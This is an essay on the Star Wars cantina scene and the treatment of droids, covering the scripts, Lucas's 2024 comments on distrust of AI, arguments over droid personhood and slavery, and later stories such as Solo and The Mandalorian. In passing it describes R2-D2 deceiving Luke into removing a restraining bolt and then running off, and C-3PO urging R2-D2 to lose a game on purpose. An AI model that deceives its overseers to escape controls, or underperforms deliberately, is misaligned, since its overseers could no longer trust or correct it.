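# "We don't serve their kind here": Star Wars droids and discrimination against machines

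## What happens in the cantina, and what did George Lucas mean by it?

*Star Wars* is an American space adventure film that George Lucas wrote and directed. It opened on 25 May 1977 and grew into a franchise of films, television series, novels and games. The story takes place in a distant galaxy where humans live among many other intelligent species and robots called droids. Partway through the film, a bartender orders two droids out of his bar, saying "We don't serve their kind here!" The exchange lasts only seconds, and the droids leave. Critics keep returning to the scene because the droids of *Star Wars* talk, worry and make friends, and because real bars once used the same phrase against people.

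"Droid" is short for "android", which strictly means a robot in human shape, but a droid can have any shape. Lucas first used the word "droid" in his second draft of the screenplay, which he finished on 28 January 1975. The science fiction writer Mari Wolf had already used it in a 1952 story, "Robots of the World! Arise!", but nobody knows whether Lucas had read it. His company, Lucasfilm, has held the word as a trademark since 1977.

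The two droids in the bar are C-3PO and R2-D2, spelled "Threepio" and "Artoo" in the scripts. C-3PO is a nervous, gold, man-shaped translator with an English accent. R2-D2 is a squat, dome-headed repair robot that communicates in beeps. It is carrying the stolen plans of a giant battle station, and the Galactic Empire's soldiers want them back. Luke Skywalker is a farm boy whose uncle has just bought both droids. He and Ben Kenobi, an elderly knight of the Jedi order, need a pilot to take them off the desert planet Tatooine, so they go to a cantina in the port of Mos Eisley where pilots drink.

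### The exchange and its wording

Until the cantina scene, almost every face on screen is human. In *We Don’t Serve Their Kind Here*, an April 2026 post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, John Gruber points out that the scene comes 45 minutes into the film and suddenly fills the screen with dozens of wildly different aliens. Lucas wanted that surprise, but he was unhappy with the creatures from the main shoot. Early in 1977, with the film already over budget, he got extra money from the studio and shot more of them.

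Luke follows Ben in, with the droids behind him. Ben goes to the bar and starts talking to a customer. The bartender shouts "We don't serve their kind here" at Luke, who is still gaping at the customers and says only "What?" The bartender explains: "Your droids. They'll have to wait outside. We don't want them here." Luke looks to Ben, who is busy, and notices several creatures along the bar glaring at him. He pats C-3PO on the shoulder and suggests that the droids wait by the speeder, their hovering car, since "we don't want any trouble". C-3PO replies, "I heartily agree with you sir," and takes R2-D2 outside. Most of the customers go back to their drinks. Luke never asks why droids aren't allowed. Ben, the nearest thing the film has to a moral authority, either doesn't notice the exchange or lets it go.

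That is the wording of the published screenplay, *Star Wars (Public Version of Fourth Draft)*, which follows the finished film closely because it was edited late. Jan Helander, who studied the successive drafts at Luleå University of Technology, found that the published text is falsely dated January 1976 and that its final editing came after production had begun, probably after the film's release (Helander (1997), in *The Development of Star Wars as Seen Through the Scripts*). The screenplay is therefore good evidence of what audiences heard but not of what Lucas had planned.

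The shooting script, the revised fourth draft of *Star Wars* from March 1976, shows what was planned. In it, the bartender says "We don't serve 'their kind' in here", which is also how many people misquote the film. His second line differs more from the film. In the script, the droids must wait outside because "We don't serve 'em here"; on screen, it is because "We don't want them here". A bar might decline to serve robots because it has nothing they could drink. "Want" rules out that innocent reading, since the bartender now objects to the droids being in the room at all.

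Luke's part changed too. In the shooting script, he apologises to the bartender ("Yes, of course. I'm so sorry.") before sending the droids away. In an earlier draft, where he is called Luke Starkiller, he also haltingly promises to bring C-3PO something, and C-3PO doesn't reply. The film has no apology, and the published text adds the pat on the shoulder. So Luke became a little warmer towards the droids as the scene developed, but he obeys the bartender in every version.

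The ban looks odd given the customers the bartender does serve. Moments later, one of them picks a fight with Luke, and the man's companion boasts of a death sentence in twelve systems. Ben ends the fight by cutting off an attacker's arm with his lightsaber. Later Han Solo, the smuggler whom Ben hires as a pilot, shoots a bounty hunter dead at his table, tosses the bartender some coins and apologises for the mess. As far as the film shows, the bartender has two rules, no droids and no blasters, but he enforces only the first, and droids are the only kind of customer he turns away.

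The rest of Mos Eisley is open to droids. In the published script, C-3PO paces outside the cantina while R2-D2 chats electronically with another droid, and robots shelter in doorways alongside "men" and "monsters". Inside, when Han asks about the cargo, Ben says there are only passengers and counts the droids among them: "Myself, the boy, two droids". C-3PO shows intolerance too. On his way into the bar, he says he can't abide Jawas, the small hooded scavengers of Tatooine, and calls them "disgusting creatures".

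Nobody in the film explains the ban. Lucasfilm's *Mos Eisley Cantina History Gallery* (2015) retells the order without giving a motive, and later writers invented some.

### How the rest of the film treats droids

The bartender is rude, but his view of droids is close to the ordinary one. Early in the film, C-3PO and R2-D2 flee a captured ship in an escape pod. They survive because the Imperials' instruments detect no life forms aboard, so an officer tells his gunner to hold fire.

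On Tatooine, the Jawas stun R2-D2 and fit him with a restraining bolt, a device that stops a droid from leaving or disobeying. They haul him into their vehicle, where C-3PO is already a captive, and later line up the droids they have for sale outside a farm. Luke's uncle, Owen Lars, asks C-3PO about his skills, tells him to shut up and buys him. He takes R2-D2 only because his first choice breaks down.

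Luke is kinder. He cleans the droids and invites C-3PO to call him by his first name. C-3PO tries "Sir Luke", then settles on "Master Luke". R2-D2, who has a message to deliver to Ben, persuades Luke that the bolt is interfering with the recording. Luke removes it, and the droid runs away. The University of Illinois Library's *Script Context*, part of an online exhibit on the shooting script, notes that earlier drafts did not include this trick. Meanwhile, over supper, Owen tells Luke to take R2-D2 into town to have the droid's memory wiped. A previous owner may be looking for R2-D2, but Owen considers the droid the family's property now. When Luke discovers the escape, C-3PO comes out of hiding and begs not to be deactivated for it.

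Even the friendliest characters talk this way when it suits them. Just before the cantina, soldiers stop the party and ask about the droids, and Ben says, "They're for sale if you want them." His bluff works only where people routinely sell droids. Aboard Han's ship, R2-D2 plays a board game against Chewbacca, Han's enormous co-pilot, who loses his temper over a fair move. Han advises letting him win. C-3PO protests that "nobody worries about upsetting a droid", and Han replies that droids don't pull people's arms off when they lose. C-3PO immediately advises R2-D2 to lose on purpose.

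The film also shows a good deal of affection for droids. When raiders tear off C-3PO's arm and he tells Luke to leave him behind, Luke refuses. Before the final battle, a mechanic offers Luke a replacement for the battered R2-D2, but Luke declines because he and R2-D2 have been through too much together. Enemy fire then hits R2-D2, and C-3PO offers his own parts for the repair. According to the University of Illinois Library's *Other Changes*, Luke ignores the damage in the shooting script, and his "Oh no" and his assurance that R2-D2 will be all right appear only in the film.

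Emmet Asher-Perrin, a columnist who finds the treatment of droids disturbing, writes in *Feral Ewoks and Other Disturbing Things* (2013) that after the opening act C-3PO and R2-D2 seem to escape restraining bolts and memory wipes and in effect join the heroes' family. In a scene that Lucas cut, Luke decides against putting C-3PO's bolt back on. Asher-Perrin adds that the pair's better treatment makes things look worse for droids in general, since people who love their own droids give little thought to anyone else's. The cantina scene fits that description, because Luke is fond of C-3PO but does not think to object when the bartender turns the droids away.

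### Lucas's explanation, 47 years on

Lucas gave his own account at the Cannes Film Festival on 24 May 2024, almost 47 years after the premiere, when he was there to collect an honorary Palme d'Or. He was answering an old complaint that his six *Star Wars* films had too few characters who were not white men. According to *George Lucas hits back at Star Wars diversity criticism* (Perry, 2024), which cites a report in *Variety*, he replied that most of the characters are aliens and that the idea was to accept people whether they are furry, green or anything else. He added that the discrimination in the films is against robots. He called this a way of saying that "people are always discriminating against something" and that sooner or later they would discriminate against robots. He thought this had begun. "We're already starting with AI", he said, with people declaring that they cannot trust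 those robots.

Perry does not quote Lucas naming the cantina, but it is the only place in the 1977 film where anyone shuts droids out for being droids, so he probably had it chiefly in mind. The explanation also suits the scene. The cantina welcomes every species and every sort of criminal but turns away two polite droids, which looks like a joke about people needing somebody to look down on.

Lucas was 80 when he made this statement about something he had written in his early thirties, and he was defending his work against a charge of prejudice. His remark about AI also dates from 2024. Distrust is also different from exclusion, since someone can have good reasons to doubt a machine's answers without objecting to its presence in a bar.

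### Evidence from the 1970s

The drafts give Lucas some support. The refusal already appears in nearly its final form in the Luke Starkiller draft, so it wasn't improvised on set. In both that draft and the shooting script, he put "their kind" in quotation marks, as if the bartender were using a phrase with a history. But he also put "droids" in quotation marks two lines later, which weakens that evidence.

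Lucas had also been thinking about what it means to own a robot one likes. In the Luke Starkiller draft, Ben and Luke cannot afford their passage, and Ben suggests selling a droid. Luke looks back with "great worry" at the two droids trotting along behind, unaware. At the dealer's, C-3PO offers to sell a few of his spare circuits instead. In an earlier draft, from 1974, an officer asks of the two robots, "Can they be trusted?", nearly the same doubt that Lucas would attribute to the public fifty years later. His general answers that loyalty "can't be programmed", but that the robots will never harm a living creature and will tell the truth to anybody who asks, so they are not suited to keeping secrets. In the same draft the taller robot complains, "We seem to be made to suffer. It's our lot in life", which C-3PO still says in the film.

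The novelisation, which Alan Dean Foster ghostwrote under Lucas's name, reached bookshops in late 1976, months before the film. Its bartender gives a practical excuse for banning droids, saying that he stocks drinks only for organic customers, but he says it with evident distaste for machines. Readers could attribute the ban to his stock, to prejudice or to both.

Lucas claimed no social message for *Star Wars* when he talked to a journalist on the set in 1976. He described his first feature, *THX 1138*, as allegory and his second, *American Graffiti*, as "sociology plus nostalgia", but Strick (1976), in *I'm telling the story of me... it might set a trend*, quotes him as calling *Star Wars* "total fantasy for today's kids". Prejudice against robots does not come up. That omission is weak evidence of what he meant, because the interview is short and a director selling a children's adventure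 had no reason to volunteer a theory about one line in a bar.

A larger difficulty is that Helander traces a theme of technology in opposition to mankind through the drafts. Lucas wanted to make clear the moral that machines cannot replace people. He could still have felt sorry for the two robots at the cantina door, but he was not obviously writing a plea on behalf of machines.

The droids' low standing also has a more ordinary source. Lucas took his first plot from Akira Kurosawa's *The Hidden Fortress* (1958), in which two squabbling peasants get caught up in a princess's escape. His 1973 synopsis turned the peasants into quarrelling bureaucrats and already included a cantina fight. The comic pair later became robots, and Lucas at first told the story from their point of view, according to the University of Illinois Library's *Early Scenes with Luke*. C-3PO and R2-D2 inherited the peasants'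 place at the bottom of the social order, where people shout at them and send them outside. On this evidence, Lucas probably meant the bartender to sound like a bigot. The only evidence that he also meant to forecast how people would treat real machines is his own statement in 2024.

Some of what makes the scene uncomfortable came from Anthony Daniels, the actor inside the C-3PO suit, rather than from Lucas. Lucas wrote the droid as an oily character, closer to a used-car dealer or a con man, and tried about thirty other voices for the part before he settled on Daniels's. Daniels played C-3PO as an English butler whose purpose is to look after people and make them happy. Both men's accounts are in the University of Illinois Library's *Dialogue Adjustments*. The line "I heartily agree with you sir" was already in the shooting script, but Daniels's butler makes it sound like a servant accepting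 his place, whereas a con man would have sounded eager to get out of a dangerous room.

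## Are the droids persons held as property?

The bartender's phrase had a recent history when the film opened in 1977. Bars, restaurants and lunch counters across the American South refused to serve Black customers until Congress outlawed most such refusals in 1964, and the students who had staged sit-ins at those counters were still in their thirties. In the Martin Luther King Day issue of his newsletter, *Notes on a Galaxy Far, Far Away*, Cyrus Patell (2022) argues that the scene would have reminded an American audience of the civil rights movement. He thinks it helps viewers tell right from wrong in the film, because the good characters treat their droids as individuals and the bad ones treat theirs as disposable.

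The comparison between the cantina and a segregated lunch counter fits the bartender better than it fits the heroes. Ben has just offered to sell the droids to a soldier, even if only as a bluff, and Luke obeys the bartender by asking them to wait outside.

In an October 2007 lecture at the University of Waterloo, *"A Galaxy Far, Far Away" My Ass!*, the science fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer criticized *Star Wars* itself for how the droids are treated. According to TheoFantastique's *Robert J. Sawyer, “A long time ago,” and science fiction’s social commentary*, a blogger's summary and critique, Sawyer compares their treatment to slavery and American racism. He complains that *Star Wars* goes along with what films such as *Planet of the Apes* (1968) had attacked. He also takes the opening caption, "A long time ago in a galaxy far, far away", as a disclaimer that excuses the film from commenting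 on anything real. The blogger thinks Sawyer misread the caption, since Lucas explained in 1999 that he meant it as a fairy-tale opening, but concedes the point about the droids.

The same blogger later suggested, in *STAR WARS Droid Treatment*, that the scene might instead reflect people's mixed feelings about robots. The idea comes from the cognitive scientist Jim Davies, who wrote in the science magazine Nautilus that *Star Wars* humanises some machines so that audiences will like them and dehumanises others so that audiences will accept their slaughter. Viewers know that a droid is a machine but still respond to it as a living thing. This reading is compatible with the racial one, since the line can use the language of a whites-only bar and still be funny because the audience is unsure whether anyone can insult a robot.

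Sawyer's charge depends on settling that doubt. In *A Longer Time Ago, Two Galaxies Crossed Paths*, a 2011 discussion of the lecture on the forum MetaFilter, one commenter objected that Sawyer assumes rather than argues that buying a droid is like buying a slave.

### Jonathan Last's argument

The journalist Jonathan V. Last tried to supply the missing argument in the Washington Free Beacon's *Are Droids Slaves?*, which appeared on 18 December 2015, the day a new *Star Wars* film opened in American cinemas. He sets aside simple machines, such as the small black boxes that scoot along the corridors of the Empire's battle station. His subject is the talking, scheming kind of droid, and he takes C-3PO and R2-D2 to be average examples. Put as steps, his argument runs like this:

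1. Luke remarks on R2-D2's devotion. To be devoted is to choose loyalty, and choice requires free will.
2. C-3PO begs Luke not to deactivate him, so he feels fear and understands something like death.
3. Owners fit droids with restraining bolts, which would be pointless if droids had no will of their own.
4. A being with free will, emotions and self-awareness is a person.
5. People in the films buy droids, sell them and give them away, and a person whom somebody else owns is a slave.

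*Pretense or Reality*, a reply on Speculative Faith, a Christian site about fantasy and science fiction, says that Last draws huge conclusions from small details. That criticism is fair when applied to his argument from devotion. Luke has worked with droids for years and says he has "never seen such devotion in a droid", so R2-D2 is unusual by his standards, which undercuts Last's claim that the pair are typical. People also call dogs devoted without crediting them with free will. A machine simply carrying out its last instructions would also have ignored its new owner and gone looking for Ben.

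C-3PO's plea not to be deactivated is better evidence of personhood than it looks, because he seems to understand the difference between sleep and death. Later in the same film, at Ben's house, he casually asks whether he may "close down for a while", so evidently he isn't afraid of simply being switched off. He is afraid of an angry owner doing it, presumably because he might never be switched on again.

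In *Feral Ewoks and Other Disturbing Things*, Emmet Asher-Perrin had already reasoned, much as Last does, that if droids would run away without bolts, they probably dislike either their work or being owned. The Speculative Faith writer offers a more mundane explanation: stolen droids may head back to their old owners because of their programming. This fits R2-D2's escape quite well. A 2006 reference book, quoted by Gibbons, Denton and Yu (2025) in *The Life of Droids*, describes the bolt as bypassing a droid's "motivational programming", a phrase that implies droids have motives but also classes those motives as programming. In any case, wanting to leave would not show that droids are persons, since farmers tether goats for the same reason.

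Last has stronger evidence from *Return of the Jedi* (1983). In a workshop under the gangster Jabba the Hutt's palace, machines pull one droid apart and press hot metal to another while it screams. The droid in charge, EV-9D9, tells R2-D2 that he will soon learn some respect. Last points out that if droids were only programs, their owner could simply program them to be respectful. One reader who accepted the Speculative Faith writer's account of the bolts was still puzzled by this scene and asked what the torture was for. It is hard to explain unless droids suffer, or at least dread suffering.

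Last is less convincing on religion. C-3PO exclaims "Thank the Maker!" as he sinks into an oil bath, and Last takes this as a sign that droids have a theology. But Gibbons and colleagues recount that in *Attack of the Clones* (2002), C-3PO greets Anakin Skywalker, who built him, as "the maker".

The largest gap is at step four, where Last uses "conscious", "sentient" and "person" almost interchangeably. Sentience in the strict sense is the capacity to have experiences. A cow has it, and most people who think cows can suffer do not call farmers slaveholders. *Of Battle Droids and Zillo Beasts* (Okapal, 2015) uses *Star Wars* to illustrate moral considerability and moral significance, among other ideas. Philosophers commonly use the first term for whether a being counts morally at all and the second for how much it counts. If droids can feel pain, they count, and what happens to them in Jabba's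 workshop is an outrage. But to show that their owners are slaveholders, Last would also have to show that droids have the kind of mind that makes owning them wrong even if the owner is kind.

C-3PO very probably has such a mind. He translates, argues, worries about next week and offers his own parts to save a friend. Last could have defended step four with examples like these. His conclusion holds for C-3PO and R2-D2 despite the weak steps in his argument, but it doesn't follow that every droid is a slave.

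Last also claims that the Empire is the enlightened side. This is partly a provocation, since the same essay calls destroying an inhabited planet prudent. His main evidence is a scene in *The Empire Strikes Back* (1980) in which Darth Vader hires bounty hunters, two of them droids. Last infers that the Empire respects droids as free agents and pays them, but the scene doesn't show whether anybody owns those two or who would collect the reward. He adds that the Empire uses few droids, which could as easily be a sign of contempt. GeekDad's *Star Wars Horror Show* (2015) also criticizes the rebels, because they seat droids on the outside of their fighters, exposed to enemy fire and unable to save themselves if the pilot dies. But it also notes that the Imperial officer who let the escape pod go did not think droids were worth a shot.

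A column in The Patriot Post (2016) accepted the slavery argument and asked why nobody had noticed before, though others had. Sawyer gave his lecture eight years before Last's essay, and the director David Fincher told a film magazine in 2014 that he had always seen *Star Wars* as "the story of two slaves" who pass from owner to owner and witness their masters' folly (quoted in GamesRadar, *David Fincher discusses meeting Disney about Star Wars*).

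### Why viewers grant droids minds

Last infers minds from behaviour, as everyone does. In Nautilus' *The Intelligent Life of Droids*, the cognitive scientist Alan Jern explains this through what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has goals and acts sensibly to reach them. We might say, for example, that a friend walks to the fridge because she is hungry. The same kind of explanation works fairly well for a cat but fails completely for a drone. Jern argues that the better it works, the more readily people credit the thing with a mind.

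The case for personhood is very strong for R2-D2. To trick Luke into removing his restraining bolt, R2-D2 had to know what Luke wanted and make him believe something false. Children generally can't manipulate people like that until they are at least three or four.

People consider more than cleverness when they judge a mind. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which more than 2,000 people judged the minds of 13 characters, including a robot. The answers fell along two dimensions, which the researchers called "agency" (planning, self-control and morality) and "experience" (hunger, fear, pain and joy). According to Jern, only humans scored high on both, while dogs and chimpanzees came close to humans on experience but not on agency.

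Jern uses the survey to explain why the droids' displays of emotion matter so much, but he leaves out how people rated the survey's robot. *Robots with Display Screens*, a later study of robot faces, reports that it scored moderately on agency and very low on experience. *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a study of whether people mind eating a gelatin robot, also notes that the survey's robot fell short most on experience. The low experience score matters because people are more inclined to grant moral rights to something they think has a capacity for experience, whereas they link agency with responsibility.

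So people don't grant robots feelings by default, and the films have to persuade them with C-3PO's moaning, R2-D2's whimpers and the screams in Jabba's workshop. The films can also withhold such cues. Jern points out that friendly droids move loosely and playfully while enemy droids march in step, even when both are the same model. He admits that the stiff ones may be just as sentient. Because changing how a droid moves can change whether it seems to have a mind, there is good reason not to treat that impression as proof.

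Jern says that viewers can only infer the droids' feelings from what they do. The psychologist Travis Langley was less careful at a 2016 fan convention, where, according to Looper's *Do The Droids In Star Wars Have Feelings?*, he said that droids would pass "any objective criterion" for sentience, although there is no agreed criterion. Shamus Young (2015), in *Knights of the Old Republic EP20*, suggests that a droid's emotions could be a user interface. C-3PO would fret so that his owner can tell he is near the limit of what he can handle, much as a phone assistant has a friendly voice because customers like one. Young admits that the torture scene contradicts his theory and says that he usually ignores the scene.

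His suggestion would be a serious one if C-3PO were a real machine, but C-3PO is a character in a story and has whatever inner life the story gives him. The video essay series Pop Culture Detective similarly argues in *The Tragedy of Droids in Star Wars* that an audience can tell whether droids are sentient only from characterisation and framing. Nothing in the 1977 film hints that C-3PO is faking. A viewer who doubts his fear on principle could also doubt Luke's grief, since actors perform both. Lucas's own statements seem to conflict. Pop Culture Detective quotes him in 1977 on wanting to take two robots and "make them into human beings", while Looper's *Star Wars Needs To Address Its Biggest Droid Problem* reports him as claiming that droids are not sentient.

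### Bicycles, dogs and willing servants

Some fans argue that droids are equipment, so a barman who keeps them out is no more a bigot than one who won't let a customer bring in a bicycle. He may just want the space for paying customers.

The bartender speaks of the droids both as property and as possible customers. When he says "your droids", he is talking to Luke about Luke's belongings, as he would about a bicycle. But he wouldn't say "We don't serve their kind here" about bicycles, because the phrase treats the droids as a class of would-be customers and rejects them all. C-3PO also understands the order to wait outside and answers politely, which an ordinary belonging couldn't do.

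Dogs have feelings and personalities, yet a bar that doesn't admit them does them no injustice. The cantina's refusal to serve droids therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone has wronged them. It is an insult only if C-3PO can understand what people think of him, and in that respect he is much closer to Luke than to a dog.

The claim that droids like serving is harder to answer. Reel World Theology's *Imago Droid* raises the question of whether making an artificial intelligence do what its makers designed it to do is enslavement. Several readers of Young's post supposed that manufacturers build droids to want a master, much as people evolved to want food and children. If so, owning a droid does not go against its wishes. One reader found it creepy to build a mind that is content to be a slave, but thought it would be much worse to build one that longs for freedom and then sell it.

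The films partly support the objection that droids serve willingly. C-3PO calls Luke "Master" unprompted and never asks for his freedom. But the films also show restraining bolts, memory wipes and a torture chamber, which owners would have little use for if they could count on willing service. C-3PO says that droids seem to be made to suffer, which suggests that he isn't satisfied as a servant. And it is somewhat circular for a manufacturer to program droids to consent and then cite that consent as permission.

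Margaret Carter had a similar difficulty when she discussed Last's essay in Alien Djinn Romances' *Cybernetic Slavery in the New Republic* (2016). She first thought that droids differ from human slaves because their owners' society manufactured them, then wondered whether programmed free will could be free. But she agreed with Last that beings who act self-aware are people and that nobody should enslave them, since behaviour is also the only evidence anyone has of other people's minds.

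Pop Culture Detective places the other droids on a vague spectrum, from characters whose deaths are sad to the battle droids of the later films, which exist so that heroes can cut down hundreds of enemies without becoming mass killers. Even the battle droids cry out and sometimes look frightened. In *Attack of the Clones*, Obi-Wan Kenobi (the younger Ben) says that if droids could think, "there'd be none of us here". Later in the same film, C-3PO grumbles that R2-D2 thinks too much for a mechanic.

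Pop Culture Detective tries to reconcile these inconsistencies by proposing that droids gradually become sentient as they accumulate memories, and that owners wipe them to prevent this. Asher-Perrin similarly attributes C-3PO and R2-D2's strong personalities to a lack of wipes. If the theory were true, routinely wiping a droid would be something like killing it repeatedly. The theory is tidy, but it is a fan's explanation for films whose writers gave droids as much mind as each scene needed. The inconsistency limits how far Last can generalise, though it doesn't make C-3PO any less of a person.

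### The heroes own droids too

In a 2013 article for *Slate*, the journalist Erik Sofge wrote that "George Lucas doesn't care about metal people." *The Plight of Star Wars' Droids* (2013), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the article at length. Sofge thinks C-3PO has every reason to be a coward, since his owners shut him down when he talks too much and alter his mind without apology. The post adds that most viewers are no more troubled by this than the heroes are. Its writer hadn't thought much about the matter before reading Sofge, and suspects that the droids' appearance largely explains why so few viewers are troubled, because science fiction that argues for robots' rights usually gives them human faces.

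Pop Culture Detective agrees that the heroes are nicer to their droids than the villains are, but finds them no more interested in droids' freedom. *Star Wars* treats the slavery of humans and aliens as plainly wrong and the ownership of droids as normal. Its jokes about droids' misery depend on this, because they stop being funny once the audience believes the misery is real. Luke, the kindest owner in the films, sends C-3PO and R2-D2 to Jabba in *Return of the Jedi* with a recorded message that offers them as a gift. The offer is a ruse to rescue Han, and R2-D2 is carrying Luke's weapon, but C-3PO learns of the gift only when the recording plays.

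The heroes' situation may explain why they don't object to the droids' exclusion in the cantina, but not why nobody brings the subject up later in this film or in the two that followed. In the cantina they are fugitives in a bar full of killers and can't start a fight over seating. A film may also show an injustice without stopping to condemn it.

Lucas came closest to addressing the problem in *The Phantom Menace* (1999), where Anakin Skywalker is a child slave on Tatooine. When asked whether he is a slave, he answers, in Looper's account, "I am a person, and my name is Anakin." He has built the droid C-3PO to help his mother. After a Jedi wins Anakin his freedom, he switches C-3PO on to say goodbye. As Gibbons and colleagues retell it, he promises to make sure his mother doesn't sell the droid. C-3PO says, "Sell me?" and Anakin leaves.

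## How have later Star Wars stories explained or answered the refusal?

The film never explains the bartender's hostility, but Marvel began building plots on it almost at once in its *Star Wars* comics. In the comics' first storyline set after the film, Han and Chewbacca get into trouble for helping a priest take a dead pilot to a burial ground, because the pilot was a cyborg. A comics blogger, quoted by the Stack Exchange user DVK-on-Ahch-To, traces several of these early stories to the bartender's line.

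### Reasons to hate droids

In *Star Wars #16*, dated October 1978, the writer Archie Goodwin introduced Valance, a bounty hunter who hates droids. Valance wants the reward for capturing Luke, but his stronger motive is disgust that Luke treats droids as friends. The issue ends by revealing that Valance is half machine. Surgeons rebuilt him after he was injured as an Imperial soldier, and he has just destroyed their hospital to get rid of the records. A review on the Classic Comics Forum suggests that the story could be read as a comment on racism, perhaps on hostility to interracial couples in the 1970s, but leaves open whether Goodwin intended that.

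In the 1979 sequel, Valance accepts rebuilt droids as payment for a killing and melts them with his gun, according to Archivum's *Star Wars (1977) 27*. He then tracks down Luke, and C-3PO talks him into a change of heart. In the official profile *Who Is Beilert Valance*, Knox recounts that Valance later fights Darth Vader to keep Luke's name secret. *The Mandalorian* used the same plot forty years later, with a good droid converting a bigot.

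The bartender has no machine parts to hide, as Valance does, and David Bischoff gave him a different reason for hating droids in "Be Still My Heart", a story in the 1995 anthology *Tales from the Mos Eisley Cantina*. The bartender, Wuher, grew up abandoned in Mos Eisley, a human among species that disliked humans, and people kicked him and spat on him. In a passage that DVK-on-Ahch-To quotes, Wuher knows that droids are harmless and that hating them is like hating a stove. He hates everyone, but droids are "the only creatures he could actually kick with impunity". His boss dislikes them because they don't drink and they take up room that paying customers could use. The 1976 novelisation had given the bartender both spite and a commercial excuse, but Bischoff gives the commercial excuse to his boss.

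DVK-on-Ahch-To concludes that Wuher is hateful in general rather than racist. That conclusion is too lenient. Prejudiced people commonly pick on a group because nobody will defend it, and Wuher can do this to droids only because everyone around him already thinks they don't matter.

In 2017, Chuck Wendig used the bartender's line as the title of a story in *From a Certain Point of View*, an anthology that retells the first film through 40 minor characters. Wendig attributes the refusal to the Clone Wars, a conflict in the later films between the Republic, whose generals were Jedi, and Separatists who fielded armies of droids. The comics blogger had been surprised that nobody had used this explanation. In Wendig's story, Wuher, the bartender, lived on Arkax Station as a boy, where battle droids killed his parents and Jedi rescued him. He thinks droids have no souls and that anyone can program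 them to murder. According to the collectors' site Bantha Skull, Wuher has to shout because the cantina's droid detector isn't working that day.

Ben's lightsaber reminds Wuher of the rescue. When Imperial troops arrive to ask about the fight, he considers informing on Ben but decides against it because of what he owes the Jedi, according to Archivum.

We Got This Covered reported the story as the reason the cantina doesn't serve droids. The story does make the ban more sensible. If any droid might be under orders to kill, keeping droids out is a safety measure, like the bartender's rule against blasters. But Wuher's loss only explains his ban on all droids and doesn't justify it, because C-3PO and R2-D2 had no part in the massacre and the same bar serves wanted criminals. Looper makes a similar objection to characters who hate droids because of the Clone Wars, since some droids fought bravely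 for the Republic.

The new motive also narrows the scene, and Bischoff's petty, knowing Wuher suits it better. In the 1977 film, the bartender's contempt is casual, and some of his customers share it. The murder of his parents can't explain their contempt. The owners of segregated lunch counters didn't need a tragedy in their past to turn people away either. Wendig asks readers to pity the bartender while the droids he has thrown out are still waiting in the street. At the end of his shift, Wuher wonders whether to change his life because the Jedi has returned, not because he has any doubt about droids.

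### L3-37 asks for equal rights

*Solo* (2018), a film about Han's youth, introduced a droid who objects to how droids are treated. L3-37 is co-pilot to the gambler Lando Calrissian, and Phoebe Waller-Bridge, who plays her, told a press conference that L3 built herself from spare parts (The Playlist's *What Makes L3-37 The Secret Weapon Of ‘Solo* (2018)). L3 first appears at a cage fight between droids, rattling the bars and shouting "We are sentient!" When Lando later asks whether she needs anything, she suggests equal rights, and he rolls his eyes and leaves. He tells Han that he would have her memory wiped if she didn't have the best navigational database in the galaxy.

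During a robbery at the mines of Kessel, L3 removes a restraining bolt from a small droid that is blocking her way. It asks what to do next, and she tells it to free its brothers and sisters "or something". A revolt breaks out and covers the thieves' escape, but gunfire rips L3 in half and she dies in Lando's arms. The crew load her into the computer of Lando's ship, the *Millennium Falcon*, because they need her charts to get away. At the end of the film, Lando loses the ship to Han in a card game.

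Most critics loved L3-37. *L3-37 and the Droid Rights Charade*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, quotes one who called her a "revolutionary queen", and argues that such reviewers confused talking about droid rights with taking them seriously. The film plays all of L3's demands for laughs, and her revolt is a distraction that helps the heroes. On the same job, Chewbacca finds other members of his species in chains and abandons the mission to fight for them, a decision the film treats seriously.

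A comic campaigner can still turn out to be right. The essay's example is Hermione Granger in the *Harry Potter* books, whose campaign to free the house-elves sounds silly until readers see how owners treat the elves. *Solo* seems to set up a similar reversal when L3 confides that Lando is in love with her and another character struggles not to laugh. Lando's tears at her death could have made the audience regret laughing, but the film moves quickly on to the escape.

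What happens to L3 next upset people most. Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Let's Talk About SOLO's Darkest, Most Disturbing Twist* (2018) describes her as "voiceless and enslaved", and points out that the audience has just been cheering while droids shed their restraining bolts. It concedes that the crew may have uploaded only her navigation routines. In that case they used a dead friend's maps in an emergency, but if they copied her mind, they put a campaigner against droid slavery to work inside a machine that other people own. Lando speaks of her as part of the ship and as making decisions there, so they apparently copied her mind.

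The novelisation explained L3's fate more fully, ComicBook.com (2018) reported, but The Mary Sue was not persuaded that she had consented. It argued that L3 had chosen to be Lando's co-pilot, whereas the *Falcon* tricks her under duress into joining with it. Punch Drunk Critics' *‘Solo’ And The Ridiculous Outrage Over L3-37* dismissed the complaints and credited L3 with Han's most famous flight.

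Uploading L3 to the *Falcon* might be excusable because everyone aboard was about to die, but that doesn't justify what happens later, when nobody looks for a way to get her out and Lando bets the ship with her in it. Pop Culture Detective thinks the writers included all this to explain a joke in *The Empire Strikes Back*, where C-3PO complains about the ship's peculiar dialect.

Academics have continued to discuss L3. In *La L3-37 Continue*, an article about droids and legal personhood, Jowitt lists the exclusion of droids from bars alongside the buying, selling and scavenging of them, and observes that most people in the galaxy take all of this for granted.

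### The Mandalorian makes an exception

Din Djarin, the armoured bounty hunter of the television series *The Mandalorian* (2019), starts out with an attitude to droids closer to the bartender's. In the first episode he turns down a droid-driven ride, saying "No droids", then pays extra for a human driver with a worse vehicle. Plante, in *'The Mandalorian' reinvents Star Wars' long history of droid racism*, connected this refusal with the one in the cantina and guessed from a brief flashback that droids had killed Din's family. He was right, and Din's past is nearly the same as that of Wendig's Wuher.

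Din then has to fight alongside IG-11, a droid who is also a bounty hunter, and admits that IG-11 isn't so bad "for a droid". Plante calls this classic racist phrasing. Minutes later, Din shoots IG-11 through the head to stop him from killing a child. A mechanic rebuilds the droid and reprograms him to nurse and protect. At the end of the season Din is badly injured, and his creed forbids him to let any living thing see his face. IG-11 replies that he is not a living thing, takes off Din's helmet and treats the wound. He then destroys himself so that the others can escape, and Din grieves for him even though IG-11 has insisted again that he has never been alive.

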